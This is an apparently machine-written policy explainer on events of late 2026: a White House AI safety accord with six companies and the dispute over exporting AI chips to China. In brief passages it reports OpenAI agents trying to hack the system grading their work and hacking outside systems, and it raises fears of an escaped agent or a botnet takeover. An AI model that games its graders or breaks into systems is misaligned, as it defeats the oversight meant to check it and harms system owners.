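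Officials drafted an executive order and circulated it within the administration. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on it had stopped, citing two people who had seen a draft.

The reason is uncertain. The law may have been one obstacle, because FINRA's power depends on a statute that requires most brokers to join. Trump could have endorsed an AI body or asked companies to support it, but only Congress could have made membership compulsory. Politics seems a likelier explanation for the timing. Announcing an American body in August would have been awkward, because Sacks was publicly attacking the idea of an AI regulator and the administration was preparing to tell other G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

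## How did the White House come to sign a safety accord in September 2026?

On September 14, 2026, President Trump dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". On September 29, he signed a safety accord with six AI companies. He does not seem to have changed his mind much, because three days before the signing he was still saying that the United States would not put "brakes" on AI. The companies brought him a text he could sign without contradicting himself, since it created no regulator, set no penalties and did not limit how fast they could develop new models.

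### The call to slow down

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Four days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to make their models more capable at a slower rate. He took the slogan from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research.

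Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that since roughly the summer, AI models had been greatly speeding up the development of their successors. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him, partly because OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

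He did not want companies to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful would give researchers time to make them much safer. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn from them what might go wrong.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
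2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei accepted that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the other three leading laboratories backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk, who wrote "Dario is right", was the biggest surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon and promised outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in the evening but added that "the details need working through".

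None of the four had said how much slower the companies should go, but Amodei did set an upper limit. He wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. On most current estimates, that limit would allow a total delay of six to nine months.

The companies also had a political reason to speak up. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and members of Congress were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill to require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

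Late that night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

### Trump's first answer

Trump responded the next day, September 13, at his golf course in Ireland. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. But he did not rule out safeguards, saying, "We could put guardrails. We can do this and that."

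Trump's officials were already discussing some at the near-daily meetings that Hindustan Times reported. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article, describes a private debate among officials about whether AI could destabilise the economy. So officials were taking seriously a subject that the president was ridiculing in public. Their meetings may have made the White House more willing to accept an agreement, though the first draft of the Accord came from the industry.

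The Accord is more directly linked to a proposal by Johnson. On September 13 he rejected an emergency moratorium on AI but called for a summit where Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major laboratories could agree on a common approach to safety, according to Basu. The proposal gave Republicans a way to act on AI before the election without passing a law, which some of them needed. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

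### What did Xi Jinping's visit contribute?

Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit in the last full week of September, and reporters expected AI governance to be on the agenda. Scott Bessent had been free to explore talks with China since the June order, and a promising outcome at the summit would have been a step towards them.

Trump lowered expectations before the main meeting, writing on September 24 that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Xi, by contrast, publicly urged that AI remain "under human control". According to the Chinese government's account, he told Trump that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

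The talks produced little else. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade site. Mills wrote that the two sides agreed only to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other about AI incidents. Such a mechanism could be useful if an escaped agent attacked a Chinese system and Beijing mistook the attack for an American operation.

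On September 26, Trump rejected closer cooperation with China on AI. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax. That made Amodei's third step unlikely while Trump was president.

The visit did make the White House look isolated. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, a commentary published during the summit, Gold (2026) argued that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's. This may have embarrassed some officials, but Trump's remarks on September 26 suggest that it did not change his mind. The visit's clearest contribution to the Accord came from a chance seating arrangement at the state dinner.

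### Who wrote the Accord?

At the dinner, Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson. Their conversation gave Zuckerberg the idea for an industry pledge, according to a source who spoke to Semafor for Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). Two other sources confirmed the story. Zuckerberg then talked with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, and circulated a draft. Huang helped win over other guests.

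Politico separately confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who called Zuckerberg the chief architect (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Two of the five said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the executives met. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The sources are anonymous, but two news organisations each spoke to several and reached the same conclusion, so Zuckerberg's role is better established than most of the reported manoeuvring over AI policy that year.

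He reportedly helped stop a government review of models in May, which Meta denies. Four months later he drafted an alternative in which companies arrange the checks themselves. The two positions are reasonably consistent, since a company that dislikes government testing may prefer an agreement it helped write to whatever Congress might pass after an election.

The executives agreed to the text at the White House lunch on September 29, less than a week after the dinner. They could agree so quickly because the text fitted on one page and avoided every question on which the companies were likely to disagree.

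### What did the companies promise?

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. This covers risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
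2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

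The first commitment is broader than the June order's review. It applies during training, so it covers internal research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, and it includes biological and chemical dangers. The clause about unintended access addresses a problem that three signatories had already admitted to, including Meta, which had disclosed a testing incident.

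The second and fourth commitments are most useful together. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team cannot do much if executives ignore it. With a direct line to independent directors, the team could take its warnings to them instead, which would help provided that the directors understand the warnings and are willing to overrule the chief executive.

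The third commitment comes closest to what Amodei wanted, but it is much weaker than the first step of his plan because an occasional visit from an auditor might satisfy it. The accord omits his second step, a limit on the rate of progress. This omission made the text easier for the other companies to accept and probably safer under antitrust law.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and they committed to the four layers whether or not the government ever makes them law. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Supporters of regulation can cite that sentence later, though it requires no concession from opponents now.

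### Who signed, and who did not?

The best-known leaders of five of the six companies signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for his AI company xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the sixth, on the day Altman spoke at OpenAI's developer conference. The White House now lists Musk's signature under SpaceX, which absorbed xAI.

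Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. This matters because Microsoft builds frontier models and Amazon's cloud business supplies such models to many customers. The Accord also doesn't cover smaller American developers or any foreign ones.

### What can anyone verify, and what happens after a breach?

Outsiders can check whether a company announces that it has hired an auditor, formed a team or convened a board committee. They will find it much harder to learn whether the controls work, because the findings go to the company's board. A company could formally keep all four promises and still run tests in an environment connected to the internet.

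The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), could help judge whether the agreement is working, but its independence is in doubt. The Associated Press said in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If they answer to the White House, they may hesitate to announce that the president's agreement is failing.

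The Accord specifies no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Other laws could still apply if a signatory lied about its compliance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, for example by claiming an audit they never commissioned, and securities law creates a similar risk for companies with public shareholders. A company that openly withdrew from the Accord would not run the same risk, because it would not be making a false statement.

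Reputation may matter more, because the signatories all made their promise to the president in public and have the same reasons to stay on good terms with his administration as they do when it reviews their models. That pressure depends on whether officials care about the promise, which is hard to predict when the president thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### The executive order and the task force

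An executive order that Trump issued the same day told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He also asked Congress to put the new term into law, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so it did not change any agency's powers. The administration's use of the term covers even spam filters, which will make it harder to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

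The president's task force on super intelligence, not the order, is responsible for carrying out the Accord. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its policy recommendations to the president should be due around February 2027, at the end of its 120 days. The task force can propose rules, but only Congress or an agency with existing powers can impose them.

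By December the task force was also supervising the Accord, at least informally. It met the companies and agreed with them on dates for the September promises, which had not included any. It still has no legal power to enforce those dates.

### The deadlines of December 3

The White House published the dates after the task force met with all six companies on December 3. The table combines these dates with the gaps described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

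| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large or powerful the team must be |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | When the auditor must finish any work |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
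| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | When the controls themselves must be fully working |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee does not meet, or finds a failure |

The last promise is especially noncommittal. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

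The order of the deadlines also limits what the first round can achieve. Companies must hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors will check are due. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. They could then confirm that a team, an auditor and a set of standards exist, but they would have little evidence about whether any of it works.

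Still, the dates make it easier to see when a company has failed to act. Before December 3, a company that had done nothing could say it was working on the Accord, but in January anyone will be able to ask it to name its auditor. According to Faisal, the task force has also arranged to communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. This makes it easier to agree on common standards, but it gives the industry's own association a central role in a process meant to check the industry.

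### Compromise or a way to avoid regulation?

On one reading, the Accord gave each camp part of what it wanted. Supporters of oversight got six companies to accept outside auditors, with checks that apply to training and to more dangers than the government's own tests. They also got the signature of a president who had just called the fears a hoax. If every leading developer soon has an auditor, written standards and a responsible board committee, Congress could require these arrangements with a fairly short law, and the companies could hardly call them impractical. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Opponents of regulation avoided a new agency and an approval queue.

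The evidence that the Accord was a way to avoid regulation is stronger. The people known to have written the text are executives, whereas a compromise between the two camps would normally have required their officials to bargain with each other. The idea came from a conversation with a speaker who had just said that the companies did not need Congress in order to slow down. The signing took place five weeks before an election in which AI was becoming an issue. Trump praised the result as "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks had dared the companies to slow down but seemed satisfied with an agreement that did not require them to.

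An agreement can help its signatories avoid regulation and still do some good. If an auditor finds a dangerous fault, it matters little whether the company hired the auditor for political reasons. The Accord also left the June order's review in place, so the oversight camp kept what it already had.

The text seems to be a compromise among the companies themselves. Amodei wanted a slower pace and a stronger government role, while Huang said at the White House that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Zuckerberg described it as an accord "that the whole industry could come to". He and Amodei both called it "a start", but they may have had different next steps in mind. By November Amodei was asking for legislation, including a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

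## Why are officials divided over selling AI chips to China?

Officials on both sides want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about what happens when Chinese companies get American chips. Some think the chips give China computing power it could not otherwise have. Others think selling them keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and takes business from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. The evidence favours the first view for now, because Huawei seems unable to make enough chips to meet demand. Officials also differ over how much trouble with Beijing they will risk, though there is less evidence on this point.

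### Deny the chips or sell them?

Opponents of sales argue that training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and that China cannot yet make enough of them. Every chip that American companies withhold therefore leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for training, research and serving customers. The Commerce Department gave this reasoning in its November 2026 rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security. The department warned that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation.

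Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is the best-known advocate of selling, and his company would profit from the sales. Most AI developers, including Chinese ones, write software for Nvidia's chips. If they can keep buying those chips, they have little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. Huawei then loses revenue and the feedback that would help it improve, while Nvidia earns money for research. Washington could also threaten to cut off the supply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

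Trump and Lutnick have been receptive to Huang's argument, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio lean towards denying China the chips, according to Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post analysis. None of the four holds either view without exceptions. Bessent accepts sales of Nvidia's older chips, and Lutnick said in 2025 that China would not get the company's best ones. In practice, they disagree about which chips China may have and how hard to pursue the middlemen who supply the rest.

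The case for denying China chips would look stronger if Chinese developers were short of computing power, if the US lead grew when controls tightened, and if few chips got past the controls. The case for selling chips to keep China dependent on American technology would look stronger if Huawei sold or invested less whenever Nvidia's chips were available, and if Chinese companies kept buying American chips against Beijing's wishes.

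### Would Huawei sell less?

When American companies sell chips to China, the country's total computing power rises by the computing power of those chips, minus any resulting fall in Huawei's sales. If Nvidia sold the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips and Huawei sold the equivalent of 20,000 fewer as a result, China would gain the equivalent of 80,000 H100s.

Huawei seems to be short of parts rather than customers. Epoch AI's researchers expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, which cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. A company that can sell everything it makes will not make less because a competitor is also selling chips. In the short run, *d* is therefore probably small, and American sales probably add almost their full amount to China's total.

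The Chinese government can keep Huawei supplied with customers and money even if Nvidia takes some of its sales. This weakens the argument that selling chips to China will eventually make it more dependent on them by reducing Huawei's revenue and so the number of factories it builds. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026), a Washington Post report, cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that the more influential parts of Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia's chips altogether. If he is right, selling more chips will not create much lasting dependence.

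Refusing to sell AI chips to China also has a drawback, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to help Huawei improve. But Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips years before the first broad American controls of October 2022, so the controls can only have sped up an existing policy, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

China's dependence on American chips would also give the United States less leverage than it might seem. The United States can block future sales but cannot take back chips already sold, and each threat to cut off supplies gives Beijing another argument for buying from Huawei. Renting would offer more leverage, since a Chinese customer's access to American-made chips in Malaysia, for example, can be cut off overnight. Anyone who wants China to depend on American chips might therefore, to be consistent, prefer renting to selling, although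 the customer would still keep any model it had already trained.

Some direct evidence suggests that restricting chip sales hurts Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of China's DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, so the shortage has slowed China's developers without stopping them, partly because they get more chips than the rules were meant to allow.

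### How many chips get through anyway?

Chips reach Chinese developers by two irregular routes. Smugglers ship them into China through companies in other countries, and Chinese firms rent them in data centres abroad. Smuggling is a crime, but renting was generally legal until November 2026.

The official figures on smuggling cover only the cases that investigators have found. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with Commerce that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". These figures reflect charges rather than convictions. The best-known estimate of the total comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle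 estimate. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

Renting foreign cloud capacity probably gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than smuggling chips does. The estimate of foreign cloud capacity available to them in 2026, about one million H100-equivalents, is roughly seven times the middle estimate for smuggling. The comparison is imprecise because the two figures cover different years and come from different methods. It still suggests that officials who want to deny China computing power should care at least as much about data centres in South-East Asia as about smugglers.

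Both routes undermine denial, because they make the controls withhold far less than intended. They also lend some support to the first step of the dependence theory. Chinese companies have gone to great trouble and expense to use Nvidia's chips, and they would have little reason to if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful.

### The decisions of 2025 and early 2026

The first reversal concerned chip sales to countries other than China. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with generous exceptions for close allies and limits on the number of chips most other countries could buy. It also placed the first controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. One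 of its aims was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Cassidy Levy's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the change as a move from broad licensing to "more tailored, risk-based controls". BIS issued guidance on diversion at the same time, but no worldwide replacement followed.

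The old text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied, since some had only restated earlier guidance. The withdrawal removed a limit on countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where officials would later see the greatest risk of diversion, but it did not let Nvidia sell anything more directly to China.

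The second reversal was over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier export controls. The government never published a rule on it. According to Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, officials told the company on April 9, 2025 that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and said five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

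In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences after all. In August Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. This was an odd condition for a security control, because the payment does not reduce the security risk. Lawyers also questioned the payment because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

China's reaction was some evidence against the theory that selling it chips would keep it dependent on American technology. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. They may have been bargaining for a better one. If so, they succeeded, because in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, this time in return for a 25% cut.

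The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into the regulations on January 15, 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse such licences. Now it would judge each application on its merits if the chip fell below limits on memory bandwidth and "total processing performance" (TPP). Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds.

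| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Direct sales to China after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| Limit in the January rule | 21,000 | 6,500 | – |
| B200, a newer chip | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

In nine months, the administration went from banning the H20 to offering the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's processing performance.

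The January rule came with conditions. An exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips before export;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

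The second condition allows more sales than it appears to. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000, with about six times the capacity of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger. BIS wrote that it wanted to ensure China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States, which is a much more modest aim than denying China the chips.

However, the rule kept BIS's presumption of refusal for Chinese companies outside China. A company in Beijing could apply for H200s to use in China with some hope of approval, but its subsidiary in Singapore would expect a refusal. Chinese companies could still easily avoid this restriction by renting computing power from a data centre that someone else owned.

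### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a data-centre company based in Singapore, has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* by Catalini and Rugaber of the Associated Press. That would be around 130,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

It is suspected of shipping chips into China, which would break export law. It is also suspected of renting chips to Chinese companies, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, an NPR report (McQue, 2026). Renting would probably not have been illegal at the time. News reports often conflate the two suspicions, but a court would have to consider them separately.

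Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In December 2025 the company said there was "no evidence" that it had exported chips to China. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, by the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), reports that on November 15, 2026 the company told the Associated Press that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate and that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, had left in August 2025. By late November nobody had reported any criminal charges.

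According to the joint statement, Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

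Press reports describe the handover differently. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that Commerce's inquiry stopped after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (summarised in 吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*). Commerce officials say that the senior official concerned neither interfered nor told investigators to share information with Nvidia. A person familiar with the inquiry also told Catalini and Rugaber that Nvidia had not intervened.

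The joint statement was meant to correct "inaccurate information", but it gives no dates after June 2025, so it does not settle this point. A transfer to prosecutors is normal once a case looks criminal, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a transfer meant to stop Commerce's investigators.

### Bessent's criticism and the November rule

The dispute became public in the second week of November 2026. By November 13, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia over a personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. China denies the allegation, and the Justice Department had not said whether it shared the suspicion. Trump defended Jensen Huang, saying he had "absolutely no idea" about any spying.

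That Friday Bessent criticised Commerce on CNBC. He wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. He said that "Commerce has the pen" and that his deputy had been pushing for the listing for months.

Commerce does not formally decide alone which companies go on the list. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury makes additions and can do so by majority vote. If State, Defense and the Treasury all wanted Megaspeed listed, as Bessent claimed, they should have been able to outvote Lutnick's department. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it can presumably delay a vote or the paperwork that follows. The other departments may also never have forced a vote.

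The delay probably mattered less than the anger over it suggested, at least for new chips, because Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. A listing would still have helped by warning off resellers, who do not have to follow Nvidia's private list.

Commerce was already working on a broader measure. Around November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in other countries. Commerce announced the rule on Sunday, November 15, two days after Bessent's interview. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses very unusual wording, describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National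 Security Council.

Departments do not normally announce that someone else wrote their regulations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". That is the natural reading, and it fits reports that Trump had told Lutnick three times to tighten controls. It fits slightly less well with The Information's report, because Commerce staff seem to have been preparing a rule before Bessent complained in public. Perhaps they had a draft, and the Treasury and the National Security Council insisted on a stricter one. Lutnick may also have wanted Beijing to blame others for the rule.

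### What the rule requires

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19 even though the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment. Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

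"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips, less than a hundredth of the capacity at Horinger. That is low enough to catch any serious training run. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds up data centres that are linked to share work. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training one large model, but it could work well for running finished models, which is easier to split among operators.

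The provision also applies when a data centre changes its customers. An operator that bought chips to serve Japanese companies needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese one. Centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS attached the licence requirement to the chip and its use in a data centre, not to logging in from abroad. This may avoid the legal weakness that led the House to pass the Remote Access Security Act, since BIS clearly controls where American chips go. Requiring a licence when a chip stays in the same building and only the customer changes is harder to justify legally. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable", so a data-centre owner may well challenge them.

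Other provisions deal with smuggling and with China's own chips:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
- Foreign chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips, and chip designers in restricted countries now have fewer ways to prove otherwise. This addresses a real gap. In 2024 analysts found a component made by Taiwan's TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip.
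- BIS formally removed Biden's diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

The five-country provision restores part of the Biden rule that the administration dropped in May 2025. That rule covered nearly the whole world, while the new provision covers only the countries through which officials think chips are reaching China. A shorter list is easier to enforce and annoys fewer allies, but smugglers can move to a sixth country. To allow for that, BIS lets the commerce secretary add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

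Under the rule, BIS will decide case by case whether to grant licences for data centres with Chinese customers. Companies that use the chips only to recommend products or posts do not need a licence. How much computing power China loses will depend on how many licences Lutnick's department grants.

### "Both sides"

Trump left for the Philippines and China on Monday, November 16, with Bessent and Lutnick on the plane. As he left, he told reporters, "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," according to Waldvogel and colleagues. He described one view as "you don't want to insult China" and the other as "do what you have to do". He still spoke of understanding both sides and deciding later, although his government had announced the rule the day before.

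Neither view, as Trump described it, is about Huawei or computing power, and neither was Lutnick's reported warning of a trade war. Dependence gives officials a strategic reason to sell chips, but fear of retaliation may have done more to delay the controls in 2026.

That fear has some basis. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump met Xi that autumn. An official who remembered this could reasonably want to avoid another exchange of restrictions, even if he thought denying China the chips was right in principle.

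Personal rivalry may have worsened the dispute. After the 2024 election, Bessent and Lutnick spent about two weeks lobbying to run the Treasury, a job Trump gave to Bessent. They have competed for influence over economic policy since. But rivalry alone would not explain why, by Bessent's account, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative agreed with him.

On November 17 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said Beijing would take "necessary measures", The Jerusalem Post reported. He also said the rule departed from a consensus the two countries had reached. Chan doubted that much would follow. He may be right, because the rule pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei, which suits those in Beijing who want self-reliance.

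### Shenzhen, the blacklist and Huang's return

Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Whether or not Xi asked for its withdrawal, the rule stayed in place, and Commerce went further the following week.

On Monday, November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List. In the Fox Business report *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, Revell (2026) says this bars the company from American-made semiconductors. The official notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, several of them part of the Megaspeed group. Exporting any item covered by US export rules to these companies requires a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)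 will presume that it should refuse applications.

The government based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or might start to, but did not say that any of them had done so. That standard is much lower than a criminal court's. Officials had been suspicious of Megaspeed since 2024 and did not have to prove smuggling to list it, which makes the long delay harder to explain. Commerce might answer that an early listing could have alerted people whom prosecutors were still investigating, though the 2025 inspection had presumably alerted them already.

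One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend itself. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it "as a conduit" around American controls and that its own investigation of Megaspeed was continuing.

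Jensen Huang returned as head of Nvidia the same week, with Trump's help. Eight days before the listing, Bessent had said on television that the company should look outside for its next leader. Trump answered the next day that having Huang back "certainly isn't a bad idea".

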